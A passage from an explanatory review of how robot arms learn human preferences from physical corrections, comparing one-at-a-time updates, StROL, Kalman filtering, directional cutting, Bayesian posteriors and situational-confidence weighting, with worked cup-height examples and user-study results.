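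A large accidental tilt is more harmful. Both updates leave the robot with worse weights than it had before the push, but the one-at-a-time robot ends up further from the correct weights because it discards the small change the person intended and learns only from the accidental one. The rule therefore depends on people being accurate enough that the intended change is usually the largest.

### Simulations with a careful and a clumsy person

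Losey and colleagues first compared the two updates on their simulated point robot, this time with three features: the length of the path, the cup's height above the table and its distance from the person. They fixed the weight on length, and the robot started with no weight on the other two. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and didn't care how near it came to them.

One simulated person guided the robot exactly onto the preferred path. For this person, the two updates produced identical behaviour and both reached the true weights, because the corrections had no side effects for the one-at-a-time rule to filter out.

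Another simulated person made random errors and also tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it. Over 100 simulations, this person corrected the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 time steps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. The all-at-once robot learned early that distance from the person mattered, and the person struggled to undo this in the second half of the task.

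These conditions suited the rule, since the simulated person wanted to change only one feature.

### The study with twelve people

Losey and colleagues then tested both updates on a seven-joint robot arm with 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. The arm took a cup from the participant and put it on a table. The features were path length, distance from the table and the cup's orientation.

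In the height task, the arm carried the cup too high, and only the weight on table distance was wrong. In the height-and-angle task, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so all the weights were wrong. Each participant did both tasks with both updates, in varying order. The researchers showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and explained how the robot would interpret their corrections under each update. They didn't tell participants to correct one thing at a time.

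The researchers measured how well the true and final learned weights aligned by their dot product, θ · θ̂. They also counted how often each weight moved in the wrong direction, and compared the features of the final plan with those of the ideal one. The table gives the results for the one-at-a-time update relative to the all-at-once update.

| Measure | Height task | Height-and-angle task |
|---|---|---|
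| Final alignment of weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Regret of the final plan | Not lower | Lower |
| Cup-angle error of the final plan | Smaller | Smaller |
| Table-distance error of the final plan | **Larger** | Smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Total distance the weights travelled | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Force and time spent correcting | No significant difference | No significant difference |

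Updating one feature at a time most clearly reduced wrong-direction updates, both for the cup weight (F(1, 81) = 44.91, p < 0.0001) and the table weight (F = 22.02, p < 0.0001). In the height-and-angle task, the one-at-a-time robot finished with much better aligned weights (p < 0.0001). The all-at-once robot's alignment dipped partway through this task as participants taught it something wrong and then had to undo it.

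In the height task, though, the one-at-a-time robot ended with a significantly larger error in table distance (p < 0.001), the only feature participants needed to correct. It did preserve the cup's angle, which had been right from the start.

Losey and colleagues don't establish why. The one-at-a-time robot more likely learned too little about height than learned something false, because its table weight moved in the wrong direction less often than the all-at-once robot's. Whenever a push turned the cup more than it lowered it, the one-at-a-time robot ignored the change in height, while the all-at-once robot still counted it.

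The rule assumes that each correction is meant to change one feature, yet it worked best when several features were wrong. This may be because people can correct several features in turn. These participants also knew how the robot would interpret their corrections, so they may have separated them more than an uninformed person would.

Participants rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at updating what they had meant to change (F(1, 33) = 5.09, p = 0.031) and less likely to learn things they had to undo (F = 10.35, p < 0.01). They knew how each update worked, which could have influenced their ratings, but the ratings are consistent with the count of wrong-direction updates. Participants didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching the task or find mistakes significantly easier to undo.

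The new rule also had no significant overall effect on the regret of the path the arm followed. A person holding the arm can keep the cup roughly where they want it even if the robot is learning badly. Better weights would matter more on the next task, when the person might not be there to help, but the study didn't test this.

According to the abstract that the Center for Human-Compatible AI quoted in 2018, people perform better when teaching one feature at a time, especially when several features need to change. The full results support this for the height-and-angle task but are mixed for the height task, and Losey and colleagues say it is not yet clear which update is better when only one feature is wrong. They also note that their robots had only two or three features, all easy for people to understand, and that practical robots will need more.

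### Reshaping the update

The one-at-a-time rule reduces unintended learning by discarding evidence. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) instead adjusts the size and direction of each update, so that a wider range of clumsy pushes still moves the weights the right way. The four researchers, two of whom (Losey and Bajcsy) had worked on the one-at-a-time rule, criticise it for slowing learning.

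They treat learning as a dynamical system, like a ball rolling towards the bottom of a bowl. The robot's estimate θ̂ is the position of the ball, the person's true weights θ are the bottom, and each push moves the ball. Let e = θ − θ̂ be the current error and g the direction of the update, so that the new estimate is θ̂ + ηg. The squared error shrinks if

‖e − ηg‖² < ‖e‖²,

which simplifies to

η²‖g‖² − 2η(e · g) < 0.

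The update has to point broadly towards the true weights without overshooting them badly. If a person pushes too hard, overshooting can make a robot swing between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it without ever settling.

For the push that accidentally tipped the cup a lot, g is (0.10, −0.30) and e is (1, 0.5). The left side is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, which is exactly how much the error grew under the all-at-once update, so the condition fails. Mehta and colleagues call the set of pushes that meet the condition the basin of attraction, and they aim to enlarge it.

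They do this by adding a second term to the update, produced by a small neural network that they train before anyone touches the robot. The training has four steps:

1. Draw a set of true weights from a prior, which describes what people are likely to want.
2. Calculate the push that would best teach those weights under the original update.
3. Add random error to the push, as a clumsy person would.
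4. Adjust the network to make the left side of the condition as negative as possible across many such examples.

The added term can be no larger than the original update, so it can cancel an update but never reverse it.

The prior matters a lot here because somebody who wanted the cup tilted, perhaps to pour from it, might give exactly the same push as somebody who tipped it by accident. The two cases need different updates, so no rule that sees only the push can satisfy the condition for both. A StROL robot can discount the tilt if its prior is that people nearly always want the cup upright, but the same prior will make it slower to learn from the person who wants to pour.

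One hundred simulated people taught a robot arm to approach or avoid a cup and a plate. StROL had significantly lower regret than the all-at-once and one-at-a-time updates, even when the people were noisier than those in its training. With the wrong prior, it did about as well as both (p = 0.40 and p = 0.30). In a simulated driving task, it predicted a human driver's behaviour better than the other methods when the driver behaved as expected, but not significantly better than the all-at-once update when the driver became more erratic.

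Mehta and colleagues also had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a cup past a pitcher. The study used three tasks with three or four features each, and StROL's prior covered two of the tasks. Participants spent significantly less time correcting the StROL robot than the one-at-a-time robot, and they found it more intuitive to teach. The StROL robot also finished with lower regret. With the one-at-a-time robot, some people kept correcting for a long time without much effect, and others gave up after a few attempts.

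This is further evidence that updating one weight at a time can be too slow when there are more than a couple of features. It's weaker evidence that StROL is a better way to interpret a push, because the StROL robot started with good information about what two of the tasks would be. Participants also didn't teach a robot that updated all its weights at once, so the results don't show whether updating one at a time was better or worse than the method it was meant to replace.

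StROL also requires the designer to choose how large the network's term should be. If it's too small, it has little effect, but if it's too large, it can pull the weights towards what the prior expects, and the person may be unable to teach anything else.

### Evidence beyond the size of the change

It isn't clear how often people have a single feature in mind when they correct a robot. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 3,585 corrections from 120 people to train a model to predict when people would correct a robot arm that was putting blocks into holes. Several aspects of the arm's motion together predicted interventions better than a single measure of path efficiency, and removing any one of them never drastically reduced accuracy. This suggests that people respond to several aspects of the motion. But the finding describes the corrections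 as a whole, so each correction could still have had a single reason. What prompts someone to step in may also differ from the feature they then try to change.

Newer methods let a correction change several weights and use other evidence, such as what the person says while pushing, to infer which ones the person meant. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to mark each feature as relevant or not, which changes how far that feature's weight can move. In the derivation of the all-at-once update, the learning rate η was the variance of the prior. In *QuickLAP*, each feature has its own variance, which is roughly η if the feature is relevant and close to zero if it isn't.

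If the person says "lower" while accidentally tipping the cup a lot, the push by itself moves the weights to about (0.10, 0), whereas the one-at-a-time rule would have updated the tilt weight. If they say "lower and straighter", both weights can move. In simulated driving and manipulation, the method reduced error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from pushes alone and with simpler ways of combining pushes and words. The language model also estimates how much each weight should change, so the gain doesn't come only from choosing the right features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes further by having a language model edit the list of features.

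A robot can also compare several corrections. A push that lowers and tips the cup could be meant to correct either feature, but if the person lowers the cup in all five corrections and tips it in only two, height is the better explanation. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots controlled by large neural networks. The person takes over, describes the problem in words and labels the type of correction. A model trained on images and text then proposes an explanation in the form of a short program, which specifies when the correction applies and what the robot should avoid, such as tilting a mug while putting it down. The robot tests each explanation against all the recorded corrections of the same type and keeps one that fits them without being too narrow or too permissive.

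The original network stays unchanged. It proposes several movements, and the robot chooses the one the program rates best. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots averaged 61.0% progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. But comparing corrections won't remove a side effect that occurs in every correction, and the robot relies on the person to say which corrections belong together.

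If moving the arm always changes two features together, even many corrections may not show which one the person meant to change. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* gives the example of dragging an arm away from a laptop, which can also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. In the paper's method, the robot's motion stays fixed and the person moves objects in a virtual copy of the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the arm's path and posture stay the same, so neither can be the reason for the edit.

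The researchers tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. When they taught the robot by moving the arm, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned something close to the right preference, two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and a fourth failed to connect the preference with the laptop. The researchers generated all the examples themselves and haven't yet run a user study, so nobody knows how readily people would choose to move the laptop rather than the arm.

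## Keeping track of what corrections leave uncertain

Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee past a laptop that sits beside a table, and a person pushes the arm away from the laptop. The new path crosses less of both the laptop and the table. Suppose also that both weights start at zero, η is 1, and the push lowers the laptop's feature count by 0.3 and the table's by 0.2. The all-at-once update sets the weights to −0.3 for the laptop and −0.2 for the table, so the robot avoids both. The one-at-a-time update changes only the laptop's weight, to −0.3, which leaves the robot indifferent to the table.

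Neither update records that the table weight is a guess. Someone who wants the coffee carried across the table, with weights of −1 on the laptop and +1 on the table, could have given the same push, because it raises their reward by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, use a similar scene to argue that a robot should track which of its estimates are unreliable. Their method keeps the form of the coactive update and adds a measure of uncertainty about the weights.

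### The Kalman filter, step by step

A Kalman filter tracks something hidden through noisy measurements, as when a radar station tracks an aircraft. Here the hidden quantity, called the state, is the person's weights θ, and each correction is a measurement, or observation. The filter needs a model of each:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + m, where m has covariance M,

Φ(ξ_h) = Φ(ξ*(θ_t)) + n, where n has covariance N.

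In the state model, the person's preferences stay the same between corrections apart from a small random drift, called process noise. In the observation model, the corrected trajectory has the feature counts of ξ*, the best trajectory under the person's weights, plus random error.

The robot stores an estimate θ̂ and a covariance matrix P. The diagonal of P holds the variance of each weight, and the other entries record how the errors in different weights go together. After a correction, the robot takes four steps:

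1. Add M to P, because the person's preferences may have drifted.
2. Calculate H, which describes how the feature counts of the best trajectory change as each weight changes. Its columns are the directions J_i that the one-at-a-time rule uses in its full form.
3. Calculate the gain K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹ and update the weights: new θ̂ = θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)).
4. Reduce the uncertainty: new P = (I − KH)(P + M), where I is the identity matrix.

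The update in step 3 is the coactive update with the gain matrix K in place of the learning rate η. The gain is larger when the robot's weight estimates are uncertain and smaller when corrections are noisy, and it can differ from one weight to another.

To see what P adds, suppose that both weights in the laptop scene start with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each weight affects only its own count. Raising the laptop weight by 1 changes the laptop count of the best path by 1, but raising the table weight by 1 changes the table count by only 0.01. Both gains are 0.99, so the estimates are about −0.30 and −0.20, as before. However, the standard deviation is now 0.10 for the laptop weight and still 0.995 for the table weight, because the robot has good evidence about the laptop but almost none about the table.

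If the robot could only avoid both objects or neither, the off-diagonal entries of P would matter. They would show that the sum of the two weights is probably negative, but that the laptop's share of it is still uncertain.

### Choosing where to be corrected

The formula for P doesn't contain the correction, so once the robot knows the scene and its current estimate, it can calculate how uncertain it will be after the next correction, whatever the person does. Losey and O'Malley have the robot use this to choose a starting position, or a virtual scene, that makes the next P as small as possible. In the example, if the robot started where the table weight affects the path as strongly as the laptop weight does, one correction would reduce the table weight's standard deviation from about 1 to 0.10.

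This partly relaxes the assumption, used earlier to derive the coactive update, that the robot never acts in order to learn. The robot still looks only one correction ahead, and it chooses the setting rather than moving in an informative way partway through a task.

In the researchers' simulated scenes, a laptop far from the robot's path was useless for learning because small corrections didn't change its feature count. The robot chose to start between the laptop and the table when it was equally uncertain about both, and closer to the table when it was more uncertain about the table.

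### Planning cautiously

Once the person stops giving corrections, the robot can use P to avoid trajectories whose reward is uncertain. Losey and O'Malley have it consider the estimated weights and alternatives one standard deviation away in each direction, giving 2k + 1 sets of weights for k features. A cautious robot picks the trajectory whose lowest reward across these sets is highest.

With the numbers above, the table weight ranges from about −1.2 to 0.8. A robot that plans with the midpoint, −0.2, might cross a corner of the table to save a little distance, while a cautious one plans for the possibility of −1.2 and goes around. If the person wanted the coffee carried across the table and nobody is there to correct the arm, the cautious robot takes an unnecessary detour.

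Finding the trajectory with the best worst-case reward is hard for an arm with many joints, so the researchers reverse the order of the calculation. The robot finds the best trajectory for each set of weights, identifies the set whose best reward is lowest, and follows that set's trajectory. This is much easier to compute, but it guards against only one set, and the chosen trajectory might do badly under another. In the simulated scenes, the cautious robot behaved almost like an ordinary one when its uncertainty was small, and kept away from the table when only the table weight was uncertain. The researchers didn't measure whether people were better off.

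### Forty-eight scenes and a biased teacher

Losey and O'Malley compared three learners: the coactive update, which they call the preference perceptron; the Kalman filter; and a Kalman filter that could choose its scenes. The 48 available scenes differed in the arm's starting position and the locations of the laptop and table. The first two learners got random scenes and ran 100 times each. The third ran once because it always makes the same choices.

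The simulated person found the waypoint with the largest error and moved it towards the matching point on their ideal trajectory. These corrections were biased improvements, so they broke the filter's assumption that errors scatter evenly around the best trajectory. Both versions of the filter still ended with smaller weight errors and less total regret over all 48 scenes than the coactive update. Choosing the scene helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other.

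The researchers set the coactive update's learning rate to the average of the filter's gains at each round, so a badly chosen step size doesn't explain its worse performance. But the filter also started with exactly the right uncertainty. In the second test, one weight started 0.1 away from its true value with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other started 1 away with a standard deviation of 1. The filter could therefore make larger changes to the second weight from the start, while the coactive update had to use one rate for both. A designer who guesses the initial uncertainty badly can't expect the same improvement.

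### How the optimal reading returns

Losey and O'Malley describe a correction as a noisy improvement that needn't reach the best trajectory. But their observation model centres the corrected feature counts on those of ξ*, which they acknowledge is analogous to noisy optimal demonstrations. So when people regularly stop short of the best trajectory, the filter has the same problem as other methods that treat corrections as optimal.

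In the cup example, suppose the person prefers a height of 20 cm, the robot's first estimate is 60 cm, and each push moves the cup halfway from its current height to 20 cm. To keep the arithmetic simple, the state is the preferred height. The prior and the noise both have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and there is no process noise.

| Push | Moves the cup from | To | Gain | New estimate | Standard deviation |
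|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 cm | 40 cm | 0.50 | 50.0 cm | 7.1 cm |
| 2 | 50 cm | 35 cm | 0.33 | 45.0 cm | 5.8 cm |
| 3 | 45 cm | 32.5 cm | 0.25 | 41.9 cm | 5.0 cm |

After three helpful pushes, the true height is more than four standard deviations from the estimate. A cautious planner would not protect against this error, because it would consider only heights between about 37 and 47 cm. The estimate keeps moving in the right direction, but the gain keeps falling, so the person would need about 80 pushes to bring it within 5 cm of the height they want. Under the plain coactive update with η = 2, as in the earlier example, the estimate moves with the person's hand and reaches 25 cm after three pushes.

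The prior is partly responsible, since the true height of 20 cm was already four standard deviations from the estimate at the start. With a much wider prior, whose standard deviation is 40 cm, the estimate after three pushes is 33.4 cm with a standard deviation of 5.7 cm. The true height was one standard deviation from the estimate before the pushes and is 2.3 away afterwards, so the corrections themselves have made the robot overconfident.

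Process noise reduces the problem. If the filter allows the preferred height to drift by a standard deviation of 10 cm between pushes, the gain settles at about 0.62 instead of falling towards zero. With the original prior, the estimate after three pushes is then 32.7 cm with a standard deviation of 7.9 cm, and after two more halfway pushes, 20 cm is within one standard deviation of the estimate. But this models the person's preference as changing between pushes, when in fact they want the same height throughout. The standard deviation also never falls much below 7.9 cm, even after 50 accurate corrections in a row.

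The simulations don't show how serious this is. They measure estimation error and regret, which both depend on how good the estimate is, not on whether the true weights lie as close to it as P implies. A robot can therefore do better than the coactive update on both measures and still be far too confident in its estimate.

### Using only the direction of a correction

The size of a push causes problems for both the coactive update and the filter. The robot in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) ignores the size and learns only from the direction, such as "left" or "up". It keeps a set of possible weights instead of a single estimate with a margin of error.

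The correction a is a change to the commands that the robot sends to its motors, applied at one moment. Jin and colleagues assume that it points uphill, meaning that a small change in that direction would increase the person's reward:

a · ∇R(ξ_r; θ) > 0.

Here ∇R is the direction in which changing the commands raises the reward fastest, and a correction can point in any direction within 90 degrees of it. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, each correction cuts the set of weights along a flat boundary, as under the improvement reading. The robot calculates this boundary for a tiny step in the direction of the push instead of the whole push. It therefore doesn't have to construct an intended trajectory, and the designer doesn't have to choose how far a push spreads.

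For the cup at 60 cm, any downward push now means only that the person prefers a height below 60 cm. The improvement reading gave a tighter limit of 52.5 cm for a push to 45 cm, but that limit was wrong for somebody who prefers 55 cm and overshot. The directional limit is less informative, but it is correct however far the person pushes, even if they overshoot.

Each cut passes through the robot's current estimate, because the current plan is the best one for that estimate and no small change can improve it. If the estimate is near the edge of the remaining set, a correction may remove only a small part of the set. The robot should therefore choose an estimate near the middle. With one unknown, this means halving the range each time. If the preferred height could be anywhere from 0 to 120 cm, the first estimate is 60 cm. Somebody who prefers 20 cm pushes the robot down at 60 cm, down again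 at 30 cm, and up at 15 cm, which makes the fourth estimate 22.5 cm.

With several weights, "the middle" can mean different things. Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set, which a robot can compute efficiently. With r weights, each correction leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume. Using the centre of gravity would leave at most about 63%, however many weights there are, but it takes a lot of computation to find. The centre of the largest ball is easy to compute, but it changes if the designer rescales a feature.

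The robot stops when the volume falls below (2ε)^r, where ε is the accuracy the designer wants. If no weight can be larger than R in size, this takes at most

r log(R/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/r))

corrections. With four weights, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 55 corrections. With 20 weights it would be about 1,500, because the number grows roughly with the square of r.

This guarantee applies to the weights, whereas the regret bound for coactive learning applies only to the robot's behaviour. But a small volume doesn't always mean an accurate estimate. With two weights, a strip 4 units long and 0.01 wide is small enough to meet the condition for ε = 0.1, but an estimate at its centre could be wrong by 2 units. This makes ε only a rough guide to the size of the error.

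Behaviour usually becomes acceptable well before the weights are exact. In a simulation in which the robot had to swing up a pendulum, the trajectory became correct after about 10 corrections and the weights after about 20. On the same task, the coactive update learned fastest with the largest of three fixed correction sizes, but its regret rose sharply after about 30 corrections, apparently because corrections that large now overshot. With the smallest size, learning was stable but slow. The update settled on the wrong weights with both larger sizes, though it still reached zero regret with the middle one.

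### Seventeen people and a quadrotor

Jin and colleagues asked 17 volunteers from an engineering college to teach two simulated robots by keyboard. An arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, had to fly through a gate. Neither robot was given the location of the obstacle or gate. Everyone played five rounds of each game with each learning method, without knowing which method was in use.

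| | Directional | Coactive update |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: rounds that succeeded | 97.65% | 80% |
| Arm: corrections per success | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor: rounds that succeeded | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per success | 3.27 | 12.20 |

The differences in success were significant (p = 0.031 and p = 0.032), and the differences in the number of corrections had much smaller p-values. With the directional method, nobody wasted an early round learning how to teach the robot.

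Part of the gap may come from the keyboard. For the coactive update, the researchers measured the size of a correction by how long the person held down a key, which is a much less natural way to indicate distance than moving an arm by hand. The directional method can also jump to the middle of the remaining set after a single key press, while the coactive update takes small steps, and this difference probably explains part of why the directional method needs fewer corrections. The study shows that directions can be enough to teach a robot, but leaves open how the two methods compare when people push a real arm.

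In a single successful run, one novice who had practised on the game then taught a real quadrotor to fly through a gate and land on a target, using three corrections. On the third attempt, the quadrotor stopped itself to avoid hitting the gate, but the novice had already given a correction, and the quadrotor learned from it.

### Learning a safety limit

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, apply the same idea to a robot that knows its task but not the limits the person considers safe. The unknown weights now define a constraint that every plan must satisfy. They assume that people step in before the robot does anything unsafe, because a correction after a crash comes too late. Each correction therefore removes from the set any weights that are inconsistent with its direction, as well as any that would make the current plan unsafe.

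They also assume that a range of weights would satisfy the person, not just one exact combination. This avoids the thin-strip problem. If every correction is valid, the remaining set contains that whole range, so its volume can't fall below the range's volume. The robot must therefore reach acceptable weights within a fixed number of corrections.

Fifteen people taught a simulated drone and a simulated arm. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in both games, averaging 15.7 corrections per success with the drone and 16.5 with the arm. The same people then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past. They succeeded in 84% of trials, with an average of 6.88 corrections.

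In the drone game, the learned limit matched only the top edge of the gate. All the targets were above the gate, so the drone kept climbing towards the top edge and people corrected it there. This gave no evidence about the bottom edge, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a new target is below the gate. The set of remaining weights would still reflect this gap, but the robot acts only on the centre of the set.

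In one test, a pendulum task with two weights, the choice of centre made little difference to the number of corrections needed. The average was 11.76 with the ellipsoid's centre and 11.88 with a random point from the remaining set, although the random choice was more variable and took longer to compute.

### One correction in the wrong direction

A single mistaken correction can make cutting fail, because the robot never reconsiders a weight it has ruled out. In the cup example, suppose the person who wants 20 cm pushes up by mistake at 60 cm. The remaining range is 60 to 120 cm, and the next estimate is 90 cm. If the person then keeps pushing down, the estimates fall to 75 cm, 67.5 cm and so on, but they never go below 60 cm, so the cup can't reach 20 cm.

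Xie and colleagues say that wrong cuts from human mistakes were the main reason for failure in their studies. In one failed drone trial, the person pressed "up" at the beginning and couldn't correct the drone's motion afterwards. The method reports that no weights in its initial range fit the person if its estimate ends up at the edge of that range. The mistaken push leaves the cup's estimate at 60 cm, in the middle of the initial range, so this check would miss the mistake.

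To remedy this, Jin and colleagues average several corrections before each cut, so only the average has to point the right way. One mistaken press among three may then do no harm, but each cut takes three presses. Averaging doesn't help when the person has no consistent goal, for example if they guide the robot to the left of an obstacle on one run and to the right on the next. For safety limits, the researchers suggest loosening each cut by a small margin or filtering out suspicious corrections, but they leave both for future work.

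Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, make cutting tolerate some false answers. Their robot learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories rather than from pushes, but it faces the same problem. They prove that, without this change, a single false answer permanently removes the true weights. They therefore collect answers in batches and count how many in each batch agree with the weights being considered. The designer sets the largest share of answers that might be false, and the robot keeps any weights that disagree with no more than that share. With a batch of ten answers and a limit of 20%, the robot keeps weights that agree with at least eight.

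The same rule could apply to directional corrections, though the paper doesn't test this. Suppose the person pushes the cup down at 60, 45 and 30 cm. With strict cutting, the robot concludes that the preferred height is below 30 cm. If it allows for one mistake in three, it concludes only that the height is below 45 cm, so it learns less when all three pushes are correct. The true weights are sure to be kept only if the designer's limit on mistakes is at least as high as the number the person makes.

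### Making weights less likely instead of impossible

A Bayesian posterior over weights avoids permanent cuts without treating corrections as optimal. The robot starts with a prior probability for each set of weights and multiplies it by the noisy version of "better than before" for every correction:

P(θ | corrections) ∝ P(θ) × Π 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·ΔΦ)),

where ΔΦ is again the change in feature counts and the product Π runs over all the corrections. Weights that disagree with a correction become less likely, but never impossible.

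Suppose the robot initially considers every height from 0 to 120 cm equally likely, and then receives the three halfway pushes listed in the table (60 to 40 cm, 50 to 35 cm and 45 to 32.5 cm). If it treats the new heights as noisy readings of the ideal, as the Kalman filter does, it gives a probability of about 0.3% to a preferred height of 20 cm or below. With the "better than" formula and β = 0.01, the probability is about 55%. The average of this second posterior, about 19 cm, is close to the true 20 cm only because the range happens to end at the tabletop. The pushes set no lower limit on the preferred height, and the posterior is almost flat from 0 to 20 cm.

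The posterior can also recover from a mistake. If the person who wants 20 cm accidentally pushes the cup up from 60 to 70 cm, a preference for 80 cm becomes about 7,700 times as likely as one for 20 cm, relative to the prior. After one correct push from 60 to 40 cm, 20 cm is about 21 times as likely as 80 cm. A strict directional cut would have permanently excluded 20 cm after the first push.

How fast the robot recovers from a mistaken correction depends on β, which the designer has to choose or estimate. If β is high, the robot almost rules out whatever the mistaken correction contradicts. If β is low, it learns little from each push. Errors can still hurt performance when a method uses a noisy comparison model. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that PEBBLE, a preference-learning method based on such a model, lost 20% of its performance when 10% of the answers were wrong.

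The other drawback of the "better than" posterior is that it takes more computation. The Kalman filter stores only an estimate and a covariance matrix, and cutting stores a list of inequalities, but this posterior generally has no such compact form. If the robot tried 20 values for each weight, it would need 8,000 combinations for three features and about ten trillion for ten. With more than a few features, it has to work with a sample of possible weights and update their probabilities after each push.

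## Corrections that the robot's features cannot explain

Suppose a robot carrying a cup has one feature, closeness to the table. A person sitting beside it pushes the arm away because it came too near their body, and the arm dips a little as it moves. The robot has no feature for distance from a person, so it measures only that the cup got closer to the table. It learns to carry the cup lower, when the person wanted it farther away from them. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example to show what happens when the person cares about something the robot doesn't measure.

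Tracking uncertainty over the weights doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the robot considers only two weights on closeness, +1 (lower is better) and −1 (higher is better), and initially gives them equal probability. Each push away raises closeness by 0.15. With the "better than" posterior and β = 5, the probability of +1 is 68% after one push and 98% after five. If the person doesn't care about height, both weights are wrong, but their probabilities must still add up to 100%, so one wrong weight gains whatever probability the other loses. A Kalman filter would also grow more certain, because its covariance shrinks by the same amount whether or not the robot's features can explain the push.

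### Letting β vary

Designers usually fix the noisy-choice model's coefficient β in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate it along with the weights. For a push u_h, their model is

P(u_h | ξ_r; θ, β) = exp(β[θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖u_h‖²]) / ∫ exp(β[θ·Φ(ξ̄_h) − λ‖ū‖²]) dū,

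where the integral runs over every push ū the person could have given, and ξ̄_h is the trajectory that push would produce. Here λ sets how much the person minds effort.

Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. A large β fits well when some weights θ make the observed push one of the best available. If the push looks poor under every θ, the best fit is a β near zero, which describes somebody pushing at random. At β = 0, the robot treats the push as a disturbance and learns nothing about the weights from it.

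Doubling θ and halving β leaves the reward part of the formula unchanged, so a value of β means little unless the length of θ is fixed. For demonstrations, where effort doesn't enter the formula, the researchers therefore consider only weight vectors of length 1. They try 19 of these with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100 and calculate the probability of every combination. This calculation is too slow to run while somebody is holding the arm, so they estimate β differently for corrections.

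### Comparing the push with the easiest one

The shortcut assumes that a person first decides what feature counts they want and then looks for an easy way to get them. The reward term θ·Φ(ξ_h) is the same for all pushes that produce those feature counts, so it cancels and only effort remains. The robot can therefore judge whether the push was efficient without knowing θ.

It searches for the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the features by the same amount. Laplace's method then gives a probability proportional to

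β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in a push. Taking the logarithm and setting the derivative to zero gives the most likely value:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

The estimate β̂ is small when a person puts more effort into a correction than it needed. For example, someone who wants the cup lower should push mostly downwards. If they pushed mostly sideways, they could have lowered the cup with much less force, so they were probably trying to do something else.

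β̂ alone doesn't tell the robot how much to learn. Bobu and colleagues collect corrections for which they know whether the robot has the relevant feature, and fit one distribution of β̂ to the corrections it can explain and another to those it can't. Starting from even odds, the robot uses these to calculate P₁, the probability that a new correction is explained. It then updates the weights by

new θ̂ = θ̂ + ηw(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)),

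which is the coactive update multiplied by a factor w between 0 and 1. With ΔΦ for the feature change, as before, and a single feature,

w = P₁ exp(θ̂·ΔΦ) / [P₁ exp(θ̂·ΔΦ) + (1 − P₁)√(ν/π) exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)].

The last term describes unexplained corrections, which are assumed to scatter the feature counts at random around those of the robot's plan. ν sets how narrow that scatter is. Because w depends on the new θ̂, the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

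### A push down and a push away

Two people push the arm of the robot whose only feature is closeness to the table. One wants the cup lower, and the other wants it farther from their body. Suppose each newton of downward force raises closeness by 0.03, sideways force does not change it, and the weight starts at zero. A push has three dimensions, λ and η are 1, and ν is π, which makes the square root equal to 1. The values of P₁ are invented for this example, but in practice they come from the recorded corrections.

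| | Wants the cup lower | Wants the cup farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Force down, force sideways (newtons) | 10, 2 | 5, 10 |
| Effort, ‖u_h‖² | 104 | 125 |
| Least effort for the same change, ‖u*‖² | 100 | 25 |
| β̂ | 0.375 | 0.015 |
| P₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New weight, coactive update | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| New weight, with situational confidence | 0.28 | 0.016 |

The robot learns almost as much as before from the person whose corrections its features can explain, and about a tenth as much from the person whose corrections they can't explain. It still doesn't move away from the second person, because no weight on closeness to the table would make it do so.

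The example also shows a weakness in the formula. The extra effort here is the square of the sideways force, so a push of 20 newtons down and 4 sideways gets the same β̂ as one of 2 down and 4 sideways, although the first is obviously aimed at the table. The robot would discount both pushes equally, and so waste a good correction when the push is firm. Trusting the light push too much would do little damage, because it barely changes the features.

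The designer also has to choose ν carefully. If it is close to zero or extremely large, the term for unexplained corrections disappears, w goes to 1, and the robot learns from every correction again. The choice of λ matters less, as long as the robot uses the same value as in the recorded corrections. Bobu and colleagues say they can't yet automate this calibration.

### Tests with real corrections

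Bobu and colleagues recorded the corrections from 12 people, who each interacted with a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The researchers asked them to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the cup's angle, intervening once per run. The arm did not learn during these runs. The researchers later ran the estimator with different features removed, so a push that was explained in one analysis could be unexplained in another. Because people often change several features by accident, the researchers calculated β̂ separately for each feature.

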